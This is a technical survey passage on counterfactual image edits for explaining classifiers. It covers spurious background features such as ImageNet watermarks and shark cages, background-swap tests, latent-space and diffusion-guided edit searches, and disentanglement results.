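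A background edit is a finding about the classifier only when it results from the classifier's use of the background. Edits that result from the choice of distance measure are a partial exception, because the search changes only pixels to which the classifier responds at least slightly. But the size of those changes depends on the distance measure, so faint changes over a large area don't mean that the classifier relies heavily on the background.

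Simple checks can expose the by-products. Rebuilding the photograph without any target class shows how much the encoding alone changes. Repeating the search with a sharper distance shows how much of the spread depends on the distance. One can also paste the original background back into the edited picture. If the new decision stands, the background changes were unnecessary. However, this doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the background, since the edited object and the edited background might each have been enough to change the decision.

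### Signal and distractor

Srinivas and colleagues define the part of an image that a classifier can safely ignore. A mask m(x) assigns 1 or 0 to each pixel value and splits the image in two:

signal = x ⊙ m(x), distractor = x ⊙ (1 − m(x))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The distractor must have the same distribution in every class y:

p(x ⊙ (1 − m) | y) = p(x ⊙ (1 − m))

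A mask that includes the whole image in the signal always meets this condition, so the signal is defined by the mask that meets it with the fewest ones on average. If people photographed cats and dogs in the same variety of places, the signal would be the animal and the distractor would be everything else.

Their Theorem 2 states that the input gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. In other words, the ideal classifier doesn't react to small changes in the distractor. The reason is easiest to see when the signal s and the distractor d are also independent of each other within each class. Then p(x|y) = p(s|y) p(d), and if cats and dogs are equally common, the ideal classifier computes

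p(cat|x) = p(s|cat) p(d) / [p(s|cat) p(d) + p(s|dog) p(d)]

The factor p(d) cancels, so the background does not affect the answer. For data like these, any background change in an edit comes from a flaw in the classifier or from the editing method.

Most large datasets are not like this. Srinivas and colleagues note that the distractor can be empty when a dataset has many varied classes, because the background then carries information about the class. In their example, a dataset mixes natural images with pictures of deep space, and no mask isolates a background that is independent of the label. They attribute the problem partly to their focus on individual pixels and leave a more general definition to future work.

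An ideal classifier can therefore use the background too. Suppose, for example, that cats and dogs are equally common, and that a sofa appears behind 80% of cats and 40% of dogs, with grass behind the rest. If the animal is too blurred to identify, the ideal probability of "cat" is 67% on the sofa and 25% on the grass. If the animal looks 100 times more like a cat than a dog, the probabilities are 99.5% and 97.1%. A background edit that changes the prediction for an unclear animal may just reflect the data, but one that changes it for a clearly visible animal suggests that the classifier relies too heavily on the background. Even a correct use of the data becomes a flaw if the classifier is used where the backgrounds are different.

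### Watermarks and shark cages

Boreiko and colleagues discovered two spurious features of ImageNet classes by looking at their edits. One was a watermark, which appeared as text-like marks in edits towards "granny smith". Almost none of that class's training images contain ordinary text, so the researchers suspected watermarks and checked the images by hand. Of 1,300 training images, 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those watermarks came from the photo agency iStockphoto. Other classes also contain watermarked images, but only this one seemed to have such a large share of a single type.

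The researchers then added the iStockphoto watermark to test photographs. In one picture of a bell pepper, the watermark alone changed the robust classifier's answer to "granny smith", with 65% confidence. The table gives the results with and without the watermark. Recall is the share of real granny smiths that the classifier recognises.

| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, "granny smith" | Recall, "granny smith" |
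|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra data | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The fall in overall accuracy is weak evidence about apples, because the watermark's lines resemble parts of other classes, such as bows and safety pins. The drop in precision is more specific to apples, because the watermark looks nothing like an apple, yet it led all three classifiers to mislabel more images as apples.

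These percentages also suggest that the mistake is rare. They are consistent with a test set of 30 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If that was the test set, the standard ResNet-50 wrongly answered "granny smith" 3 times without the watermark and 22 times with it. That is a sevenfold increase, but the watermark would still almost never make the classifier mistake another object for an apple. So the edits identified a feature that the classifier uses, but measuring how much the feature matters took a separate test.

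The other discovery was that edits towards "white shark" very often contained a grid, whereas edits towards "tiger shark" or "hammerhead" did not. In one photograph of a coral reef, the edit towards "tiger shark" added a shark entering from the left, but the edit towards "white shark" added only the grid. Many of the training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver. The researchers found this without starting from any picture of a white shark. A heatmap of important pixels can't do that, because it can highlight only what is already in the picture. However, the evidence for the cages comes from the edits and the training photographs, without numbers like those for the watermark.

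### Swapping backgrounds and removing objects

The watermark experiment can serve as a general test. When an edit raises the suspicion that a classifier relies on a background feature, researchers can add that feature to new images, or remove it from new images that contain it, and count how often the decision changes. They should use new images because the search tailored the original edit to a single picture. They also need a control, since cutting and pasting can disturb a classifier even when the new background isn't misleading.

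*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) included such a control in an early version of this test. The study grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted the objects onto new backgrounds. A standard ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the unaltered images correctly, 82.3% when the new background came from the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Of the 19.9-point drop with random backgrounds, 13.9 points also occurred with backgrounds from the right class, which leaves 6.0 for the misleading class information. Without the control, the whole drop would look like reliance on the background. Across five classifiers trained on ImageNet, the difference between same-class and random-class backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points.

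Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is a worst case because they tried many backgrounds for each object, so it doesn't measure how often backgrounds mislead the classifier in practice.

Swapping a whole background can't show which part of it affected the classifier, so Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, removed one kind of object at a time. Their method, SPIRE, uses COCO, a set of everyday photographs with outlined objects. When they covered the people in photographs that also contained a tennis racket, the classifier's answer for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time, although the racket was still there.

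Photographs rarely contain grey boxes over people, so the box itself could have caused some of these changes. In unaltered photographs, Plumb and colleagues found that the classifier detected 86.6% of rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they were not. This agrees with the removal test, though rackets without people nearby may also be harder to spot for other reasons. Training on the altered images can also teach the classifier that grey boxes mean rackets, if every image with a box contains a racket.

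Among about 2,700 pairs of objects, SPIRE found 29 in which removing one object changed the answer for the other at least 40% of the time. Some would not have stood out in the training data. People appear in 54% of photographs and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, yet the classifier used people to detect toothbrushes. In a separate experiment, the researchers made 13 pairs of objects appear together more and more often in training. For five pairs, this did little or no harm to the classifier. A correlation between two objects in the training data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to use one to detect the other.

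An encoder's robustness to backgrounds also depends on its training objective. *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) compared image encoders trained on the same image–text pairs with different objectives. The encoder trained to predict text features from images and image features from text was more robust to backgrounds than those trained with the objectives of CLIP and the similar model SigLIP.

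### Measurements on recent models

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from photographs of other classes, and ranked the backgrounds by how closely classifiers associate the background's class with the object's. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar pairings. The trend held for every model after the researchers accounted for the object's position and size and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. For some backgrounds, though, more often those with buildings or other human surroundings, accuracy rose as the pairing became less similar.

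After the objects were erased and the holes filled in, six representative models still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Part of this accuracy might come from traces that the filling left behind.

A background can also affect a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. They compared swaps between land and water with control swaps between two backgrounds of the same type, and found that the background shifts the margin, the gap between the two highest scores. When the models declined to answer images with small margins, using a threshold meant to let them answer 80% of images, they answered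 the worst-served combination of bird and background 13 to 22 percentage points less often than images overall. A background test that counts only changed answers would miss such effects.

Telling a model to ignore the background doesn't necessarily stop it from relying on the background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, gave this instruction to Qwen3-VL-Thinking, an open model that reasons about images. It classified 86.5% of the Waterbirds images correctly, but only 70.6% in the worst combination of bird and background. Some birds may be harder to recognise, so the background may not explain the whole gap.

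Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used a stricter control on 40 open models that answer questions about images. They erased an object but left the things that usually accompany it, and then asked whether the object was there. For comparison, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the same edited image. A model's reliance on context is the difference between the two error rates:

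reliance = error on the erased object − error on the unrelated object

Because both questions are about the same image, a general tendency to answer "yes" largely cancels out, as does any general confusion from the editing. In tests on two models, placebo edits shifted the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Across 18 models, reliance measured this way predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs. This is good evidence that the test measures more than a reaction to altered images.

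*Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes a similar test in which another object replaces the one in question. Five open models from the Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL families still answered "yes" in 27% to 50% of cases. These figures include any general tendency to say "yes", so they are harder to attribute to the surroundings.

### Steering the search away from spurious features

Some researchers try to keep spurious changes out of the edit in the first place. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, divide the classifier's internal features into causal factors, which determine the true label, and spurious factors, which merely accompany it. A variational autoencoder learns this division. An auxiliary classifier g then learns to predict the label from the spurious factors alone, and the search minimises

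L(F(x′), y′) + α L_S(z, z′)

Here F is the classifier preceded by a diffusion model that filters out noise, and y′ is the target class. The outputs of g for the original and edited images are z and z′. The penalty L_S grows as z and z′ move apart, and α sets its weight. The search can still change the spurious factors, but doing so increases the penalty.

This penalty doesn't keep individual pixels unchanged, so the program makes another edit with an l1 penalty and marks the area around that edit's strongest changes. It then uses the diffusion model to blend the original image back in outside that area.

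On portraits edited to add or remove a smile, the method's flip rate was 97.9%, compared with 77.5% for ACE, an earlier diffusion-based method, and FID improved from 5.9 to 3.9. On photographs of horses and zebras, the flip rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%. The method makes effective and tidy edits, but these scores don't measure whether it has separated causal from spurious features correctly. It learns the division from images and labels. If a watermark reliably accompanies apples, it predicts the label just as an apple's skin does, and identifying it as spurious requires outside knowledge.

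### Whether suppression hides the flaw

A user may be looking for exactly the changes that this method suppresses. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on the spurious factors, but argue that changing them often gives no meaningful or actionable explanation. This is reasonable for advising someone how to obtain a different decision, but less convincing for someone checking the classifier. If Boreiko and colleagues' search had penalised text, it might have produced only greener, rounder peppers, and the watermark problem could have gone unnoticed.

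In one of the paper's examples, ACE edited young faces to look old and gave some women dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues treat the patches as artefacts and attribute them to the link between beards and age among the men in the data. But if a dark chin raises the classifier's score for "old", the patch is a correct and useful finding. Adding similar patches to new photographs of women would show whether they raise the score.

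Their experiments with different values of α also support the objection. The flip rate fell steadily as α rose, and the researchers conclude that many of the successful edits at lower values had relied on spurious shortcuts. If so, the method produces cleaner pictures by leaving out part of what the classifier does. But the evidence is not conclusive, because any additional penalty makes the search harder. A fair comparison would apply an equally strong penalty to features that the classifier doesn't use.

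Edits that expose a flaw can also help to repair it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five ways of correcting classifiers that rely on spurious features, in tests with little data and very strong spurious correlations. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds counterfactual edits to the training data, improved the classifiers most consistently. It was also the only method that didn't need labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. The original training data lacked examples such as a bell pepper with an added watermark, still labelled "bell pepper", and a search that holds the spurious feature fixed can't produce them.

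A second search that penalises spurious changes is still useful alongside an unrestricted one, much as Wachter and colleagues ran their law-school search with race fixed at each value. The unrestricted search can reveal that the classifier uses a watermark, and the restricted one can show whether changes to the fruit would also be enough to change the classification.

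## Searching in the latent space of a generative model

A search in latent space changes the input of a generative model instead of the pixels. The model turns that input into an image, so with a good model every candidate should look real. The edit may still spread into the background, because the model can couple the background to the object.

### Encode, climb, decode

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, use the method in its simplest form. A generator g turns a list of latent numbers z into an image g(z). The program first encodes the original image by finding latent numbers for which g(z) is close to x₀. It then repeats the step

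z ← z + η ∇ f(g(z))

where f is the target class's score, η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to z. When the score passes a threshold such as 99%, the program decodes z and returns the image. The classifier and the generator both stay fixed. There is no distance term, so the edit stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops at the threshold.

How well the first step works depends on the generator. A normalizing flow is a network with an exact inverse, so it encodes any image without loss. However, it needs as many latent numbers as the image has values, and it uses a lot of memory. An autoencoder has an encoder, but the encoding is only approximate. A standard GAN has no encoder, so a separate procedure, GAN inversion, searches for latent numbers that produce an image resembling the original.

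### What a latent step does to the pixels

The decoder's Jacobian J is a table with one row per pixel value and one column per latent number. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes with that latent number. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the ordinary input gradient. A small latent step therefore changes the image by about

η J Jᵀ ∇f

whereas a step in pixel space would change it by η∇f. The matrix JJᵀ is the whole difference between the two searches. If the decoder stretches a latent move of length 1 into an image change of length s along one of its main directions, JJᵀ multiplies that part of the gradient by s². Directions the decoder cannot produce have s = 0 and drop out.

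In pixel space, three quarters of the rise in the invented linear classifier's score came from 3,000 off-manifold weights of 0.1, and the rest came from ten tangent weights of 1. If a flow has a stretch of 1 in the tangent directions and 0.01 in the others, the latent step changes each tangent direction by 1 and each off-manifold direction by 0.01² × 0.1, or 0.00001. The 3,000 off-manifold changes then account for only 0.03% of the rise.

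### The theorem and its conditions

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that a well-trained flow has such small stretches. They assume that the data fill a thin layer of thickness δ around a lower-dimensional surface, and that the flow's distribution differs from the real one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence below some ε between 0 and 1. Their first theorem states that, as δ goes to zero, so does the factor s² in every direction perpendicular to the surface. This is because the flow must squeeze a wide range of latent values into a very small thickness to fit nearly all its images into the layer.

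The second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, which are not exactly invertible. The conclusion is the same, but it requires a stronger assumption, that the generator can produce every image on the data manifold. Real generators often can't, as their poor reconstructions of unusual photographs show.

Both theorems describe a limit, so they don't quantify the off-manifold change that remains for a given photograph and model. They also concern only directions that lead off the manifold. A change from one realistic background to another runs along the manifold, so neither theorem implies that it is suppressed.

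### Tests on a helix and on images

The clearest test used a helix in three-dimensional space as the data manifold because its exact position is known. In 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 after searching in the input space and 0.01 after searching in the latent space of a flow.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned handwritten fours into nines, made celebrities blond and gave healthy chest X-rays an enlarged heart. The latent edits closed the top of the four but kept its stroke width and slant, and in the portraits they changed mostly the hair. The researchers also tested the edits on simpler classifiers that they had trained separately. Latent edits changed these classifiers' predictions more often than pixel edits did, which suggests that the latent edits contain real features of the target class. The evidence is weakest for the X-rays, where the simpler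 classifier was only 70% accurate.

Another test used a network that counts people in video frames from a shopping mall. Pixel edits made it detect heads where nobody was standing, but they did not have this effect on a second counting network. Latent edits added pedestrians to the images, and the two networks gave similar counts.

Adding a penalty on pixel distance, as REVISE does, kept the edited portraits closer to the originals, but the edits then transferred less well to the separate classifier.

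### An example of entanglement

Take a picture described by two numbers, one for the object and one for the background, and a decoder with the Jacobian

| | First latent number | Second latent number |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 | 0 |
| Background | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The classifier depends only on the object, so its input gradient is (1, 0), and a pixel search would change only the object. In the latent search, Jᵀ∇f is also (1, 0), so only the first latent number changes. But that number also controls part of the background, so the image changes by JJᵀ∇f = (1, 0.8), which means the background changes by 0.8 for every 1 of change in the object.

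The decoder can leave the background unchanged. Raising the first latent number by 1 and lowering the second by 1.33 changes the image by exactly (1, 0). But that move has a length of 1.67 in latent space, and a move of length 1 raises the score by the same amount. As in pixel space, the smallest edit depends on how the search measures distance, and latent distance here favours changing the background too.

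### Why correlated data cause it

This coupling can come directly from the training images. Suppose object and background each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because one species of bird usually sits in front of leaves. If a linear decoder receives independent latent numbers with a variance of 1, its images have the covariance matrix JJᵀ. To match the data, it needs

JJᵀ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

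with the semicolon separating the rows. This is the matrix in the example. Rotating the latent coordinates replaces J by JR, where R is a rotation, but (JR)(JR)ᵀ is still JJᵀ. So in this simple case, every decoder that fits the data gives the same edit. The background changes by the amount one would predict from the change in the object, which makes the result typical of the training data but misleading about the classifier.

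Moving along a single latent coordinate would avoid the problem if each coordinate controlled one factor, such as beak length or background. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. They show that for any two or more independent latent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible functions mix all the factors with one another but leave their joint distribution unchanged.

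The simplest case has two independent, normally distributed factors, z₁ and z₂. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 have the same distribution as the originals. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images from them, but changing either of its latent numbers changes both factors. Training uses only the images, so it can't determine which version is right. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even an infinite supply of images would not help.

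The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real images may have structure that a suitable model could use. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple or artificial images. Settings and random starting values affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

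Correlated factors make the task harder still. In the linear example, a decoder with one latent number for the object and another for the background would have zeros off the diagonal of J. The object and background in its images would then be uncorrelated, so it could not fit the data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) shows more generally that a generative model that fits correlated data cannot be disentangled, and reports the same failure in a study of 4,260 models. A few labels were enough to realign the latent numbers afterwards.

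Labels don't help if the method also requires the latent parts to be statistically independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that independent parts cannot encode correlated factors, even when every training image has full labels. It proposes conditional independence instead, which roughly means that the part for the bird and the part for the background may be related across the whole dataset, but not among images of the same kind of bird.

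### Paths through regions without data

A latent search can also leave the manifold by crossing a gap in it. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024), Pegios, Feragen and colleagues trained a flow and a VAE on points from a curved surface with a hole in the middle. Ordinary gradient steps went straight through the hole in both latent spaces. Under Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem, latent search suppresses steps perpendicular to the surface, but a path across the hole runs along the surface, so the theorem doesn't rule this out.

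The remedy is to measure latent distance by what the decoder does. Pegios and colleagues use a decoder that returns an average image μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z), which grows away from the latent codes of the training data. With Jacobians J_μ and J_σ, they define the matrix

M(z) = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

and multiply the latent gradient by M⁻¹ before each step. Near the edge of the data σ changes quickly, so M is large and steps in that direction become short. This is a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring length that varies from place to place. In the example with the hole, the new paths went around it.

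The same correction can remove entanglement. If σ is constant, the image changes in the direction J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, which is (1, 0) for the two-number picture, so the background doesn't change. But a flow has as many latent numbers as pixel values, so its J is square and the formula reduces to the ordinary pixel gradient, including any adversarial noise. The correction is therefore useful only if the latent space is much smaller than the image, in which case it projects the input gradient onto the directions the decoder can produce.

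Pegios and colleagues tested the method only on tabular data. On census records, with a five-dimensional latent space, 100 steps and no distance penalty, the method reduced the average distance from an edited record to its nearest training record from 0.33 to 0.06. The flip rate also fell, from 99% to 96%, and average confidence from 0.94 to 0.85. With 50 steps, the corrected search flipped only 70% of the decisions. On credit data, the distance fell only from 0.026 to 0.021, and the flip rate fell from 100% to 92%. Applying the method to photographs would require good uncertainty estimates, and the existing techniques for VAEs work only in low-dimensional spaces.

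### Plateaus and steep jumps

Even a good latent space doesn't make the classifier's score easy to optimize. In *Clarity* (2022), Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues applied REVISE to handwritten digits. One attempt to turn a 5 into a 1 produced a shape that resembled no digit, although the classifier gave at least 99% probability that it was a 1.

To find out why, they moved in a straight line between the latent codes of two digits and recorded the classifier's score for the second digit. The score stayed near 0, jumped steeply and then stayed near 1, in some cases with smaller peaks along the way. They attribute the jump to the training data, which contain almost nothing between a 5 and a 1, so a classifier trained on images can put its boundary anywhere in the gap. The VAE then compresses this gap into a thin layer of latent space. When the search crosses that layer, the classifier's confidence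 jumps past the threshold and the search stops, often before the image looks like the target.

The gradient can also be close to zero on the plateaus. For two classes, the gradient of the score p is the gradient of the raw output from which the network computes p, multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p = 0.001. Maximizing log p removes the factor p, but REVISE's loss already does this, so vanishing gradients can't be the main reason for its failures.

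Clarity, the method that Theobald and colleagues propose, trains several classifiers directly on the latent codes and minimises their average loss plus a latent distance:

(1/M) Σ L(Cₘ(z′), y′) + λ d(z, z′)

Here C₁ to C_M are the classifiers, y′ is the target class, and z and z′ are the original and edited codes. The outputs of these classifiers change more gradually along the path, and averaging them reduces the effect of any one classifier's quirks. In the examples shown, the digits became much more convincing. Averaging 50 image classifiers in REVISE made little difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from training in latent space.

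Clarity's classifiers were about 96% accurate, compared with 99% for the image classifiers. More importantly, Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that the method can explain only the classifiers it trains itself. On portraits, its results were broadly similar to REVISE's, though REVISE sometimes changed the person's gender or added makeup when the goal was a new hair colour.

### What gets lost in encoding

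The difference between the edited image and the original has two parts:

g(z′) − x₀ = [g(z′) − g(z₀)] + [g(z₀) − x₀]

where z₀ is the code found for the original image. The first part is the result of the search, and the second is reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error can be large enough to be mistaken for an explanation. In one of Dombrowski and colleagues' portraits, the GAN failed to reproduce an arm, and in another it changed a detailed background. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) shows three faces for which encoding alone altered the profile, the eyes or the hair.

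Dombrowski and colleagues display the difference between the edit and the reconstruction, which isolates the changes made by the search from reconstruction error. But the edit then explains the classifier's decision about the reconstruction, which may differ from its decision about the original. Copying original pixels back can remove reconstruction error only outside a marked region. A flow has no reconstruction error, but its latent space is so large that it also contains a code for every adversarial example. These codes usually lie far from the original image's code, so the search is unlikely to reach them, though it still could.

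### Listing what changed

Goldwasser and Hooker accept that a latent edit may change several things and attach a list of them. They encode a portrait with StyleGAN3, a GAN that produces detailed faces, and climb the score until it reaches 0.75, or lower it to 0.25 if the original answer was positive. For each labelled attribute a, such as lipstick or glasses, a separate model gₐ estimates how likely the attribute is before and after the edit. The attribute's importance score is

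φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a

and the range is 1 for a yes-or-no attribute. The attribute models are cheap to train because they are simple logistic regressions on the latent codes of 10,000 portraits.

For a classifier of perceived gender, the scores for one edit towards "male" showed less makeup, less lipstick and less wavy hair. Another edit visibly shortened the hair, but no score recorded this because the dataset has no label for hair length. Goldwasser and Hooker did not compare the quality of their edits with those from a wide range of other methods, because they were aiming for ease of use.

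The scores help describe an edit, but calling them importance scores overstates what they show. In the two-number picture, an accurate background model would give a change of 0.8 for a feature the classifier never uses. To find out whether lipstick affects the classifier's output, one would have to change only the lipstick.

### Editing one direction at a time

Disentangled diffusion autoencoders (DiDAE) are designed to make such separate changes. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes a version in which a fixed image encoder, such as CLIP, turns the picture into a list of numbers, its embedding. A dictionary supplies directions in the embedding space, ideally one per concept, and the program moves the embedding along one of them. A diffusion model then generates the edited picture from the new embedding and a second code, extracted from the original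 picture, that preserves details such as texture and background.

With labels, the program chooses perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labelled concepts as closely as possible. Without labels, it uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most. On artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background, SVD found separate directions for the brightness of the square and of the background, but mixed horizontal and vertical position. Any rotation of the two position axes describes the data equally well, which is the ambiguity in Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

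To explain a classifier, Bender and Morik imitate it with a linear score w·z on the embedding, and reverse that score by moving along direction vₖ:

δ = −2 (w·z) / (w·vₖ) · vₖ

No gradient search is necessary, but the step can be far too long. For example, with w = (2, 1) and z = (1, 1), the score w·z is 3. Changing the score to −3 along the first axis moves the embedding to (−2, 1), but doing so along the second axis, which has a smaller weight, moves it to (1, −5). If no real picture has a value near −5 on that axis, the diffusion model has to generate an image from an embedding unlike any in its training data.

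In the extended version of October 2026, Bender and colleagues move each coefficient only to its lowest or highest value in a validation set. If that range were −1.5 to 1.5 in the example, the first edit would still change the decision but the second would not, which correctly indicates that the second direction isn't enough by itself. Each coefficient is limited separately, so their combination can still be unrealistic.

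DiDAE was compared with DAE, a diffusion autoencoder that makes all its edits along a single direction, and with SCE, the gradient-based search from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. An edit counts as a non-adversarial flip if it changes the predictions of both the original classifier and a second classifier trained to imitate it. Gain is the share of the original classifier's remaining error that retraining on the edits removes.

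| Images | Method | Non-adversarial flips | Gain | Edits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | DAE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57 |
| | SCE | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 81.9% | 77.0% | 48 |
| Portraits, blond or not | DAE | 53.6% | 5.0% | 16 |
| | SCE | 96.5% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 58.9% | 35.5% | 14 |
| Tissue slides, tumour or not | DAE | 41.8% | 12.5% | 1.1 |
| | SCE | 43.0% | 22.2% | 0.02 |
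| | DiDAE | 58.3% | 35.0% | 0.35 |

DiDAE is much faster than SCE, but SCE changes the decision more often on the squares and the portraits. Bender and colleagues give more weight to gain, because a meaningless pattern that changes one classifier's decision can also change a second classifier's, but retraining on such patterns doesn't improve accuracy on real images. DiDAE has the highest gain on the portraits. Its lead on the tissue slides is less certain, because its results varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run. The January and October figures are hard to compare, because SCE's flip rate on the squares rose from 36.0% to 92.1% between the two papers.

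These scores don't directly measure whether an edit changes one thing at a time, so Bender and colleagues plotted how much each edit changed the relevant feature and the misleading one, such as hair colour and gender. DAE's edits to portraits changed both, whereas DiDAE's mostly changed one or the other. This is good evidence of separation, though the directions for the portraits were defined using labels. When there are more concepts than embedding dimensions, a sparse autoencoder can supply the dictionary. It learns a large set of directions and represents each picture with only a few of them. In pictures that each contained several three-digit numbers, switching off one direction removed one number and left its neighbours intact.

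The updated method also detected a shortcut in a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. It ranked the 6,144 directions in a public dictionary by how often an edit changed the real classifier's output while moving the intended coefficient. The direction for railway tracks ranked second, behind one for the body of the car. Retraining on the railway-track edits raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, so the shortcut had caused few errors.

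Checking the finished picture with the real classifier was essential to this ranking. In a similar test with fireboats and lifeboats, a direction labelled "hertfordshire" changed the linear imitation's answer for 309 images, but only 4 of those edits passed the check. A direction for the water jet, which the researchers had deliberately made misleading, changed the imitation's answer for 444 images, and 92 of those edits passed.

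The edits were also less local than expected from the one-direction design. Many edits for railway tracks rearranged the whole scene, and some removed the railway car. Bender and colleagues suspect that varied photographs form several disconnected manifolds, so changing the class forces the decoder to jump from one to another, but they have not tested this.

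## Steering diffusion and flow models with the classifier

A latent search chooses an input for the generator and accepts whatever image comes out. A diffusion model builds its image in many small steps, so a classifier's gradient can change the image at each step, and the model can correct unrealistic changes before the next one. Many recent counterfactual methods work this way. Their edits are much more realistic than those of a pixel search, but only if they can get a useful gradient from a classifier that wasn't trained to provide one.

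### Classifier guidance

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. After t steps, the noisy version of the original image x₀ is

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

where ε is random noise and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. At aₜ = 0.5, the picture and the noise each have a weight of 0.71. To remove one step of noise, the model predicts the mean μ(xₜ) and the variance Σ(xₜ) of the slightly cleaner image, and draws the next image from that normal distribution.

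To make a counterfactual edit, the program adds noise to the original only up to some intermediate step, which destroys fine detail but preserves the layout. It then denoises step by step, and each time it moves the mean towards the target class k:

guided mean = μ(xₜ) + η Σ(xₜ) ∇ log p(k|xₜ)

Researchers call this classifier guidance, and η is its strength. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives

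∇ log p(x|k) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(k|x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which points towards more realistic images, and the classifier supplies the second. A pixel search uses only the second. Most methods also subtract the gradient of a distance to the original image. Because Σ shrinks as the noise disappears, the classifier can change the picture a lot in the early steps and very little in the last ones.

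The starting noise level determines how much of the original image the model regenerates. With little noise, the picture can hardly change, but with a lot, the model also redraws parts unrelated to the classifier's decision. Guidance strength involves a similar trade-off between changing the decision and keeping the picture intact. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied both settings, one at a time, for edits that add or remove a smile. Its method uses a flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model, and mixes the original with noise in simple proportions.

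| Share of noise at the start | Maximum guidance strength | Flip rate | FID | Facial attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 86.4% | 3.40 | 1.42 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 99.6% | 2.18 | 1.30 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 99.9% | 5.42 | 3.27 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 93.5% | 2.21 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 99.7% | 5.82 | 3.40 |

Going beyond the middle settings produces almost no additional flips, but more than doubles both the FID and the number of attributes that change. In another guided method, Oueslati and colleagues found that too much guidance gave the smiling faces glowing white teeth.

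### Gradients on noisy images

Classifier guidance originally used a classifier trained on noisy images. This approach can't explain an existing classifier, because retraining it on noise would produce a different one. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs, so its gradient on a partly noised image is a poor guide to what it would respond to in a clean one.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, found that the classifier guides edits poorly when applied directly to the noisy images. Only 19.7% of their edits to portraits changed its decision, compared with 8.6% when they added and removed noise without guidance. They also tried using the gradient at the original photograph for every step, which avoids the noise but ignores everything the edit has already changed. With this gradient, 70.0% of edits changed the decision,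 but the FID nearly doubled, from about 50 to 99.

DiME reached 97.9%. At every step, it copies the noisy image and fully denoises the copy with the diffusion model, without guidance. The classifier receives only this clean image. The loss combines the classifier's output for the target class with a perceptual distance from the original image.

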